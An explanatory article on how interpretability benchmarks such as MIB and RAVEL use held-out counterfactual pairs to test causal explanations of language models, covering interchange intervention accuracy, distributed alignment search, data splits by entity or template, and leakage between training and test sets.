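# Held-out counterfactual test sets in benchmarks for causal interpretability

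## How is an explanation of a neural network tested by intervention?

A held-out counterfactual test set is a collection of paired inputs for testing a causal explanation of a neural network, kept separate from the pairs used to build that explanation. A causal explanation matches a part of the network to a concept, which lets researchers predict how the output will change if they alter that part in a particular way. They test the explanation by making the alteration and checking the output against the prediction. Several benchmarks now score explanation methods this way, and some hide part of the test from the people who develop the methods.

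The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs internally, and mostly concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, holds a list of numbers for each token, with no labels for what the numbers represent. This list, called a hidden vector, has hundreds or thousands of entries in current models, and the entries are often called neurons. Attention heads update the vector with information from other tokens, and small feed-forward networks (MLPs) process each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

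Finding a pattern in a network's internal values is not enough to explain its behaviour, because the network may not use the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents the months in a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on the model and found that it works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, much as it would for an ordinary sum, rather than by moving round the circle. It converts 14 to February only in later layers. When they copied internal values from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually produced February.

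### A causal account of the task

Testing an explanation starts with writing it down as a causal account, a small step-by-step procedure that solves the task using named variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives a causal account of adding two-digit numbers. The procedure first extracts the ones and tens digits of both numbers. It then sets a variable $X_{\text{Carry}}$ to 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9, and to 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer comes from the ones digits, and the leading part is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.

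This account gets every sum right, but a network with no internal carry might do so too. Researchers must therefore show that the network reaches its answers by the same steps. They call the account a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the account always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, including ways to measure approximate matches, which are the usual case in practice.

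### Swapping a value in the account and in the network

The standard test is the interchange intervention. It needs a base input $b$, on which the model runs, and a counterfactual input $c$, which supplies a value to swap in. In the benchmark's example, the base is 17+25 and the counterfactual is 30+47. The base has ones digits 7 and 5, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The counterfactual has ones digits 0 and 7, so the carry is 0. Running the explanation on 17+25 with the counterfactual's carry of 0 leaves the last digit at 2 but makes the leading digit 1+2+0 = 3, so the output is 32.

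The answer 32 is useful because it is wrong for 17+25. If the network has a carry and the researcher has found it, swapping that part alone should make the network output 32 as well. Swapping an irrelevant part would leave the output at 42, and swapping in the whole answer from the other input would give 77.

In the account the swap is trivial, since somebody wrote the variables down. In the network it requires a decision about where the carry is, and there is no reason to expect it in a handful of individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network of two hidden neurons that computes logical AND. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and

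$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ .$$

The output is "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1,1). The obvious explanation has one variable for each input. We first assume that the first neuron carries the first variable, and test this with base input (0,1) and counterfactual input (1,1). Setting the first variable to its counterfactual value changes the explanation's output from false to true. Making the same swap in the network changes $h_1$ to 0.60 but leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the output stays false and the explanation fails the test. However, rotating the two hidden values back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we swap the first of these and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is true, as predicted. The explanation is correct,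 and the first test failed because it used the wrong coordinates.

A featurizer is an invertible function $\mathcal{F}$ that re-describes a hidden vector in new coordinates, called features. An alignment is the claim that a set of features $\Pi_X$, at a particular layer and token, plays the role of the causal variable $X$. To test this claim, researchers run the network on the counterfactual input $c$ and record the values of $\Pi_X$. They then run it on the base input $b$, overwrite those features with the recorded values, convert back with $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, and let the remaining layers run normally.

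One pair proves little, so researchers repeat this over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs and count how often the two outputs agree. In the benchmark's notation $\mathcal{H}$ is the account and $\mathcal{N}$ the network. For each pair, let $u = \mathsf{Get}(\mathcal{H}(c),X)$ be the value that $X$ takes when the account runs on $c$, and let $v = \mathsf{Get}(\mathcal{N}(c),\Pi_X)$ be the values that the aligned features take when the network does. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then

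$$\mathsf{Faith}(X,\Pi_X,\mathcal{H},\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[\, \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow u}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow v}(b) \,\big].$$

The arrow means "force to this value". The square bracket equals 1 if its two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues leave out pairs in which the network gets the base or counterfactual input wrong, so that a bad score reflects errors in the explanation rather than in the network's arithmetic.

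### How methods search for the features

In the AND network the right rotation was easy to see. In a language model something has to search for it, and the main tool is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced. DAS looks for $k$ perpendicular directions in the hidden vector, which form the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{R}$. To swap only what lies along those directions, it replaces the base vector $\mathbf{h}_b$ with

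$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{R}\left(\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_b\right),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_c$ is the vector from the counterfactual input. Everything outside the subspace stays as it was.

Training starts from random directions. For each training pair, the account determines the target output, such as 32 for the pair above. DAS makes the swap, runs the rest of the network, and computes a cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the network gives the target less probability. Gradient descent then adjusts $\mathbf{R}$ to reduce that loss, while the network's weights and the account stay fixed. For the carry, Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions and about 30,000 training examples.

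Desiderata-based masking (DBM) takes a fixed set of coordinates, in the simplest case single neurons, and learns from the explanation's predictions which ones to swap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without task labels, to represent a hidden vector as a few active features out of many. DBM can then select which of those features to swap.

### The score depends on the pairs

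IIA is an average over pairs, so it depends on which pairs are used. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes such scores as expectations over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution changes the claim being made. One of the experiments compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%.

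The carry example shows how an intervention can seem to confirm the wrong explanation. Some of the benchmark's pairs flip the carry and hold most other things fixed, such as base 17+75 and counterfactual 11+71. Without its carry, 17+75 comes out as 82, which is also the correct answer to 11+71. A swap therefore produces 82 whether it moves the carry, the tens digit of the answer, or the whole answer. On such pairs, Mueller and colleagues found what looked like a carry in Llama-3.1 8B, at the last token in the middle layers. On randomly chosen pairs, the same features failed the test completely. They conclude that the features probably encoded the tens digit of the output. The mistake would have shown up on base 17+25 and counterfactual 30+47, where moving the carry gives 32 but moving the tens digit gives 72.

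In random pairs, the base and the counterfactual have the same carry about half the time. The account then predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing counts as correct. The benchmark therefore mixes the two kinds of pairs equally. On the mixture, DAS reached 65% at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B. This is a modest score, because copying over the whole answer should already give the right result on most of the half that flips the carry. The model may have no carry to find. Feucht and colleagues later traced its addition to features that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The schoolbook method doesn't work this way, though the finding doesn't strictly rule out a carry somewhere else.

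A middling score can also be an average of very good results on some pairs of inputs and very bad results on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 Small to evaluate formulas of the form "(A and B) or C". They then tested whether a set of features at an early position carried the final answer, and got an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which pairs worked, they found two groups. In the first, "A and B" was false, so the answer was simply C, and a feature that tracked only C appeared to carry the answer. In the second, "A and B" was true, so the answer was true whatever C was. Swaps mostly worked within each group and mostly failed across groups. Anyone who drew pairs only from the first group would have reported a nearly perfect alignment.

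### Why the training pairs cannot supply the score

The problem described so far would arise even if someone had guessed the explanation. DAS adds another, because it chooses its directions to maximize IIA on the training pairs. For one variable in a multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues let DAS use a subspace with half as many dimensions as the residual stream. In Llama-3.1 8B, whose hidden vector has 4,096 entries, specifying such a subspace takes about four million numbers, but there were only about 300 training examples. With that much freedom, DAS can find directions that fit the training examples even if they fit no others. In this case the directions also worked on the test pairs, where IIA averaged 94% across layers, but no one could have known that from the training score alone.

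To test whether DAS can create behaviour that a network lacks, Geiger and colleagues ran it on a network with random weights, which performed at chance on its task of comparing pairs of objects. DAS could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose when they made the layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour. That is fair for small layers, but the results also show that IIA depends partly on the size of the layer DAS searches.

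The same paper shows how recent the concern for held-out pairs is. Its main results are perfect alignments, with an IIA of 100%, on that comparison task and on a language task. The tables report the best IIA from three runs on training data, although the team had also built separate test pairs. This is probably harmless for the comparison task, which had 640,000 training pairs and at most 32 neurons in the layer. The language task had 10,000 to 24,000 pairs and subspaces of up to 256 dimensions, so its result deserves more caution.

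Besides memorising particular pairs, there is a risk, raised in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), that a variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs researchers used to locate it. This worry grows as the search tools become more powerful. In statistical terms, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts it, explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on unobserved data. For example, the carry and the tens digit score equally on one kind of pair but differently on another, so no amount of extra data of the first kind would distinguish them.

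### Four kinds of data, four decisions

A set of pairs that was used to make a choice can't give an unbiased test of that choice, so benchmarks split their data by the decision each part is used to make.

| Data | Decision |
|---|---|
| Training | Which directions or mask to use, as set by gradient descent |
| Validation | Settings that the developer picks, such as the size of the subspace or the learning rate |
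| Public test | Whether one version of a method looks better than another during development |
| Private test | How a finished method ranks against others |

Developers can see the first three, but for the private test they must send their featurizer to the benchmark's host. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open competition that used the benchmark, describes this procedure.

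Researchers can easily use test data for validation without noticing. Feucht and colleagues tried subspaces of 1 to 8 dimensions on some tasks and 1 to 16 on others, and reported the size with the best test IIA, so they made a validation decision on test data. This probably inflated the result only slightly, since the largest size usually scored best, but the published figure is still the best of several test scores. A variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace along with the directions, which moves that decision into training, where it should be made if the method allows. A public test set makes the same mistake easy to repeat on a larger scale. A developer who tries thirty versions of a method and keeps the one with the highest public score has used the test set for validation.

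## What can be held out, and what does each choice test?

A held-out test differs from the training data only in some respects. For example, an alignment might identify certain features as carrying the country when a language model completes "Paris is in the country of". If the alignment is right, swapping in those features from a sentence about Tokyo should make the model output Japan. We could check this on two cities that were never paired in the training data, on a new wording, or on cities that never appeared in the training data. These checks catch different mistakes. The table orders the options roughly by how far the test departs from training.

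| New in the test | Mistake it exposes | Mistake it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of familiar inputs | Memorising individual pairs | Memorising each city's country |
| Prompt templates | Relying on one wording | Memorising each city's country |
| Entities, such as cities | Memorising each city's country | Copying everything about a city, not just its country |
| Attributes or causal variables | Copying everything about a city | Confusing two variables that give the same answer on every pair used |
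| Counterfactual types | Confusing those two variables | An explanation that holds only for this task |
| Tasks or models | A method that suits only one task or model | A method flexible enough to fit any model |

The order is rough because a test can be strict in one respect and lax in another. For example, a test that uses new cities but old wordings will not show whether an explanation depends on the wording. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities, therefore provides one split by entity and another by template.

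### One hundred cities

A flexible featurizer could store, for each city in its training data, a change to the hidden vector that makes the model output that city's country. We would learn nothing from this lookup table about how the model represents countries, but it could still pass the test, depending on how the data is split between training and test sets.

One hundred cities give 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of a base and a counterfactual. If we put a random quarter of them (2,475) in the test set, no test pair occurs in training. But each city belongs to 198 pairs, and it would be missing from training only if all 198 landed in the test set, which has a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>122</sup>. A lookup table with an entry for each training city therefore covers every city in the test and scores 100%.

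If we hold out 25 cities instead, the other 75 give 5,550 training pairs, and the 25 give 25 × 24 = 600 test pairs in which both cities are new. The table has no entry for any of the 25 cities, so it fails.

That leaves 3,750 pairs with one new city and one familiar one, which we should drop or score separately. In half of them, the familiar city is the counterfactual, so the table still gives the correct output, which is the counterfactual's country. If we tested on every pair that contained a new city, the table would get 1,875 out of 4,350 right, or 43%, which could easily be mistaken for the score of a partly correct explanation.

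Biologists who predict which proteins interact have run into the same problem. The paper *SPRINT* describes how Park and Marcotte sorted test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the proteins appeared in training. Nearly all test pairs in the datasets researchers had been using contained two proteins seen in training, compared with only 19.2% of pairs in a large database of human interactions. According to *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, splitting by protein instead of by pair cut the scores of popular methods from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

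New pairs of familiar inputs are an easy test, so failing on them is strong evidence against an explanation, while passing is only weak evidence in favour. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry with Boundless DAS, using 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing between runs and 64 for the final test. The alignment failed that test, since the swap produced the predicted answer on only one of the 64 pairs in one version of the model and eight in another.

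### What the stricter split costs

Holding out a quarter of the cities leaves only 6% of the pairs for testing, which is a problem when there are few entities. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) swaps entities in four domains. The largest has 50 entities and 2,450 pairs, but two of the others have only 10 entities and 90 pairs each. Holding out three entities in one of these smaller domains would leave six test pairs.

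The training set shrinks too, from 7,425 pairs to 5,550 in the city example, so a lower score might only mean that the method had less to learn from. Researchers who train classifiers to detect category words ("animal" for "dog") have argued about this. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), requiring different words in training and test cut the dataset from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) reports no dramatic drop under such a split, and notes that an earlier study with large drops had trained on a relatively small set. Researchers can correct for this by shrinking the random split's training set to the same size before comparing the scores.

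The drop is also informative because its size depends on the method. In *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018), a classifier that used only word vectors lost 11.5% when the test words were new, while versions that also used dictionary definitions mostly lost 2–3%.

*Instantiation* (2018) discards fewer pairs by dividing the test pairs into many small groups and, for each group, removing from training only the pairs that share a member with it. If we tested one pair of cities at a time, we could train on the 9,506 pairs among the other 98 cities. However, we would have to train a new featurizer for each group, so the final score would measure the method rather than any single alignment.

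### The same experiment with and without shared names

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this matters for interchange interventions. Their task uses sentences that mention two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The causal variable is whether the giver is mentioned first or second. They replaced the linear featurizer in DAS with an invertible neural network and trained it on a million interventions.

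In one experiment on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, IIA distinguished the trained model from one with random weights only when the featurizer's training and test sets used different names. When the two sets shared names but no sentences, the featurizer reached nearly perfect IIA even on the random model, which could not do the task at all. When the names differed, no alignment was found in the random model. In the trained model, the same kind of featurizer still worked perfectly, and a linear one worked fairly well.

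New inputs do not solve the problem in general, though. Sutter and colleagues also used a task that Geiger and colleagues had used to test DAS, which involves comparing pairs of objects. Its inputs are lists of random numbers, so practically every test input is new and there are no names to memorise. The most complex featurizers still got an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights. Presumably the featurizers learned to do some of the comparing themselves, which works as well on new inputs as on old ones.

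### Why attributes are hard to hold out

Testing on new cities also doesn't reveal whether a featurizer copies too much. If we copy Tokyo's entire hidden vector into a sentence about Paris, the model may well output Japan as the country, and this can work for any city. To catch the mistake, we have to test a different attribute, such as language. If the features carry only the country, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same swap.

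Checking for side effects on a second attribute is fairly easy, but holding out an attribute altogether is much harder. A method would then have to find, say, the time zone without having trained on time zones. DAS learns its directions from the outputs that the causal account predicts. For this attribute those outputs are time zones, so holding them out leaves DAS with nothing to train on.

An SAE avoids this only in part. It learns its features without labels, but somebody still has to decide which ones carry the time zone. Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features and selected the relevant ones with a classifier trained on the attribute's labels. We could keep an attribute out of the SAE's training and supply its labels only for selecting features. That would test whether the SAE's features suit a new attribute, but not whether the method can find the attribute without labels.

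A method that takes its instructions in words might do better. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network that reads a description such as "the country of a city" and chooses which tokens and directions to swap. In principle, it could accept a description of an attribute it had never trained on. Their experiments do not show whether this would work, because they trained on every attribute they scored.

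Sun and colleagues found a shortcut that holding out cities would not have caught. The second network had access to the attribute queried in the base prompt, and it learned to swap nothing when this differed from the attribute in its instructions. This let it pass the test for side effects without separating the attributes, so they had to hide that part of the prompt from it.

### New counterfactual types, tasks and models

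Swapping either of two variables can give the same answer on every pair of one counterfactual type. In the multiple-choice task of Mueller and colleagues, the causal account first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is the fourth choice, D, in the base and the second choice, B, in the counterfactual. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer with the second letter, B, and swapping in the counterfactual's letter should also make it answer B.

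If the counterfactual's choices are instead labeled R, S, T and U, swapping the position still gives B, because the base's second letter has not changed, but swapping the letter gives S. The benchmark includes counterfactuals that change the position, the letters, or both. A developer who had trained and tested only on counterfactuals that change just the position might have confused the two variables, just as the carry could be mistaken for the tens digit in some pairs.

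Changing the counterfactual type can also change the question, particularly for circuits. Mueller and colleagues note that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the recipient over an unrelated name rather than naming the recipient. A circuit might do one and not the other, so failing on a new type may only mean that the task changed. A changed task is a weaker explanation when an alignment fails, because the causal account predicts an output for any pair of inputs. An alignment that fails on a new type is wrong at least for that type.

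A new model can only test whether the same method succeeds again, because an alignment refers to a place in one network and can't be reused on another. Huang and colleagues ran their comparison on Llama2-7B and advise anyone choosing a method for a different model to repeat it there. New tasks also mostly test the method. Mueller and colleagues picked two tasks that interpretability researchers had studied heavily and two that they had not, because repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that don't hold on others.

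An explanation can sometimes carry over from one task to another, as it did when Feucht and colleagues copied values from an ordinary sum into a question about months.

A method's success on many models is impressive only if the method could have failed. When the training and test sets shared names, Sutter and colleagues found alignments in Pythia models of every size they tried, including two that were too small to do the task.

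### Leakage between splits

A split leaks if the training data contain something that should have been new in the test. Shared names are the simplest case. The HyperDAS training and test sets had no prompts in common, but the training set included all 3,552 cities in RAVEL, so each of the 3,374 cities in the test set had also appeared in training. The scores can therefore be used to judge how well the method handles new prompts, but not new cities.

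Shared templates leak information in the other direction, and they also produce near-duplicates. The arithmetic data of Mueller and colleagues contain six wordings of each sum. If a random quarter of such prompts went into a test set, 99.9% of the test prompts would have the same sum in training in another wording, so the split has to keep all six wordings of a sum in the same set.

Other links are harder to see. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses customer-service tasks for AI agents. Splitting them by task number would have left six airline identifiers and 71 retail ones (users, reservations or orders) on both sides, so the paper groups all tasks that share any identifier and assigns each group as a whole. Grouping would not work for the city pairs, because every city is paired with every other and all the pairs would form one group. For those, we have to divide the cities first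 and then make the pairs.

It helps to check for overlap at several levels. *FocusMem* (2026), on memory for agents that operate websites, removes a training example if it shares an identifier, an annotated example, or a template (the task with its specific details blanked out) with a test task. If there is no label to match on, similarity can be used instead. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, drops test pages that are too similar to any training page. This requires choosing a similarity threshold, and a loose one leaves some leakage.

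### Held out is not the same as private

Holding data out limits what training can memorise, while keeping data private limits what the developer can tune to. If we publish the 25 held-out cities, a developer can tune to them even though no featurizer has trained on them. Keeping the random quarter of the 9,900 pairs secret would stop anyone from tuning to it, but the lookup table would still score 100%. A benchmark needs both protections, which is why Mueller and colleagues' private test for the task of naming the recipient uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

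Validation data need to be held out in the same way as test data. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* reports that when the validation set shared words with the training set, tuning favoured memorisation, and the chosen settings did worse on new words. With 100 cities, we might use 50 for training, 25 for validation and 25 for testing. That gives 2,450, 600 and 600 pairs, and discards almost two-thirds of the possible pairs.

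## How does a benchmark test explanations on unseen entities and attributes?

The task in RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) is to find features that change one fact about an entity without disturbing the others. A single hidden vector for "Paris", for example, carries the city's country, continent, language and much else. Huang and colleagues put half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the validation and test sets.

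### Entities, prompts and splits

The benchmark covers five types of entity, each with its own attributes and prompt templates.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
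| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

Some pairs of these attributes are more closely related than others. A city's country determines its continent, while its time zone is only a good clue to its country. Latitude and longitude are mostly unrelated, but both are numbers.

The benchmark uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt ends where the model must supply a value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". An entity prompt, taken from Wikipedia, only mentions the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The base input is always an attribute prompt, so that there is an answer to check, but the counterfactual can be either kind. Entity prompts make stricter counterfactuals because "Tokyo is a large city" doesn't prompt the model for a continent, so the model is unlikely to have already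 computed an answer that could be copied.

In the Entity setting, the training, validation and test sets contain different entities but use the same templates. The Context setting instead varies the templates and keeps the entities the same. Neither setting tests new entities in new templates, so a featurizer could pass both tests and still fail on that combination.

Searching a model for a fact is of little use if the model gets it wrong, so for their experiments on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept only the 2,800 entities on which the model was most accurate, along with the best templates. The model answered 94–97% of the remaining prompts correctly, depending on the entity type. For cities, this filtering left about 15,000 test pairs in the Entity setting and 33,000 in the Context setting.

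### Scoring a swap

Suppose we think we have found the features for continent. We record their values while the model reads "Tokyo is a large city" and swap them in while it reads a sentence about Paris. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with Asia, but still complete "Paris is in the country of" with France. The first result counts towards the Cause score and the second towards the Iso (isolation) score.

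To define these, let $A(e)$ be the value of attribute $A$ for entity $e$, and let $e_b$ and $e_c$ be the entities in the base and counterfactual inputs. Let $\hat{y}_{A'}$ be the model's output after we swap the features for $A$ in a base prompt about attribute $A'$. For an entity type with $k$ attributes,

$$\mathsf{Cause}(A)=\Pr\big[\hat{y}_{A}=A(e_c)\big],\qquad \mathsf{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A'\neq A}\Pr\big[\hat{y}_{A'}=A'(e_b)\big],$$

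$$\mathsf{Disentangle}(A)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathsf{Cause}(A)+\mathsf{Iso}(A)\big],$$

where $\Pr$ is the share of test pairs. The overall score averages Disentangle over the attributes of each entity type, and then over the five types.

Two useless methods get about 50% on this scale. If copying Tokyo's whole vector always worked, it would score 100% on Cause and close to 0% on Iso. A swap that changes nothing scores close to 0% on Cause and close to 100% on Iso. The baseline for comparing scores is therefore 50% rather than zero.

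### Results on Llama2-7B

| Method | What it learns from | Entity (%) | Context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the full vector | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | Hidden vectors | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Hidden vectors | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Counterfactual outputs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Counterfactual outputs | 56.5 | 57.3 |
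| Multi-task DBM | Counterfactual outputs | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS (MDAS) | Counterfactual outputs | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Principal component analysis uses the directions along which the hidden vectors vary most and, like the SAE, needs labels to select the features for each attribute. The linear adversarial probe searches for the subspace that a linear classifier needs to predict the attribute.

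By this measure, the SAE did no better than leaving the model unchanged. On new cities, intervening on its features preserved the other attributes 81.9% of the time but changed the intended one only 23.7% of the time. Copying the full vector scored below 50% because even that often failed to transfer the answer.

MDAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, has the best score in both settings. Ordinary DAS trains only on pairs where the output should change, so nothing in its training discourages it from moving other attributes as well. MDAS adds pairs where the output should stay the same:

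$$\mathcal{L}(A)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathsf{Cause}}(A)+\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A'\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathsf{Iso}}(A').$$

Each term is a cross-entropy loss. The first is low when the model outputs the counterfactual's value for $A$, and the others are low when it keeps the base's values for the other attributes. On new cities, adding the other terms raised Iso from 51.3% to 89.8% but lowered Cause from 73.0% to 57.1%. Overall, the extra terms added 8.3 points on new templates but only 3.6 on new entities, so some of what MDAS learned about separating attributes was probably specific to the entities it trained on.

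Huang and colleagues released the benchmark with its test splits, so developers can evaluate on them as often as they like. The published figures also come from whichever layer did best on the test data.

### What the unseen entities revealed

Huang and colleagues found the clearest sign of memorisation in a simpler experiment, where they trained linear classifiers to read each attribute from the hidden vectors at layer 7. With familiar entities in new templates, accuracy was 99–100% for all 23 attributes, including laureates' birth years and the past tenses of verbs. With new entities, it was 96% for continent and 78% for country, but only 1% for birth year and 0% for past tense. The past tense result was almost inevitable, because a classifier can't output a label that wasn't in its training data and almost every verb has its own past tense. The birth year result is better evidence, because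 the 928 laureates share only 145 birth years.

Interventions on verbs also generalized poorly. MDAS changed the intended attribute for only 8.8% of pairs of unseen verbs, compared with 26.8% for familiar verbs in new templates. For past tense alone, the figure on unseen verbs was 1.2%. Ordinary DAS transferred the past tense of unseen verbs 92.0% of the time, but left the other attributes intact only 11.9% of the time. It had probably found features for the verb's identity, which the model then used to work out the past tense. If so, there may have been no separate past-tense feature for MDAS to find.

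Cities gave better results, but only from about layer 8. In early layers, the features that MDAS found for country failed to change the country of unseen cities. They worked fairly well at layer 8, and Iso then rose from about 50% to about 80% by layer 16, where the combined score peaked. A plausible reason is that the early vectors do little more than identify the city, so a "country feature" learned there amounts to a list of the training cities, which could have looked like a real feature if tested only on those cities.

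### Attributes that resist separation

Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate at any layer. The features DAS found for a city's country also changed its language, and vice versa. The same happened with latitude and longitude. Continent and time zone changed along with almost every other attribute. For example, swapping the continent features DAS found changed the time zone 62% of the time. MDAS removed most of these side effects, but it couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude.

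Either the methods are too weak to separate these facts, or the model doesn't store them separately. Huang and colleagues note that a perfect score may not be possible. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, despite their different training objectives, which suggests that the model is the cause. But all five methods look for linear subspaces or sets of neurons, so they could have missed a nonlinear way of telling the attributes apart.

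RAVEL doesn't hold out any attributes, and the methods developed on it have mostly been trained on all of them. In 2026, Li and colleagues used MDAS to isolate the language attribute of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Their training data included all five of the other city attributes, with five pairs about language for every pair about another attribute. Their test for side effects therefore covered only attributes that they had trained MDAS to leave unchanged.

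We could easily run a partial version of the missing test by omitting time zones when training MDAS to find the country, then checking whether swapping the country leaves the time zone unchanged. This avoids the usual difficulty with held-out attributes, since MDAS needs no time-zone labels to learn about countries. Ordinary DAS is the extreme case, because it trains on no other attribute. Its country features left the other attributes of new cities intact only 30.1% of the time, compared with 82.7% for MDAS. Swapping features that MDAS has separated from five attributes might well still change a sixth, such as the city's population.

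### HyperDAS and familiar entities

HyperDAS, which finds features from a description in words, improved on the best previous scores on RAVEL. Its second network computes a vector $\mathbf{v}$ from the description, and HyperDAS then reflects a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions across the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. The reflected directions are still perpendicular to each other, so each description gives a subspace of the kind that DAS learns. On Llama3-8B, Sun and colleagues report an average Disentangle score of 84.7% with a separate HyperDAS for each entity type and 80.7% with one for all five, compared with 76.0% for MDAS.

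These scores are for new prompts about familiar entities, so we can't infer from them that a method would work on new entities, such as unseen verbs. Sun and colleagues tested two verb attributes, past tense and singular. HyperDAS changed the intended attribute 93.0% of the time, and MDAS did so 74.3% of the time. In earlier tests on Llama2-7B, MDAS scored under 3% for the same attributes of unseen verbs. Familiarity can't explain the whole gap, since MDAS had reached only 17% and 24% on Llama2-7B even with familiar verbs. Sun and colleagues also used a different model and had fewer attributes to keep fixed.

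It is also unclear whether HyperDAS finds where the model stores a concept. If the model stores a city's country in a particular place, we would expect HyperDAS to both read and write it there. But for three-token city names, it mostly read from the last token of the name in the counterfactual input and wrote to the second-last token of the name in the base input. When Sun and colleagues made it treat both inputs alike, its average fell to 76.9%, about the same as MDAS, but almost all of the loss came from verbs and occupations. The constrained version did slightly better than the original on cities, so the improvement over MDAS there does not depend on this asymmetry.

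### Sparse autoencoders on RAVEL

RAVEL has also become a standard test for SAEs. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tried to separate a city's country from its continent using four publicly available SAEs. They trained a mask to choose which features to swap. The best SAE scored about 70%, the same score they got by choosing among single neurons, and the other three scored lower. DAS scored about 95%.

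GPT-2 Small can recall few such facts, so only 40 cities were left after filtering. Chaudhary and Geiger split the 1,600 possible pairs at random, so the test cities had also appeared in training. They did this to give the SAEs the best chance, which makes the SAEs' poor result more convincing. They also treat the 95% for DAS as proof that country and continent have separate linear subspaces, but this is less secure, because a hidden vector with 768 dimensions has plenty of room to fit 40 cities one by one.

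The SAEs do poorly partly because they don't reproduce the hidden vector exactly. At layer 1, replacing the vector with one SAE's reconstruction, without swapping anything, cut the model's accuracy on these cities to about half. Another SAE's reconstruction cut it almost to zero. Low scores can therefore come from a damaged vector as well as from badly chosen features.

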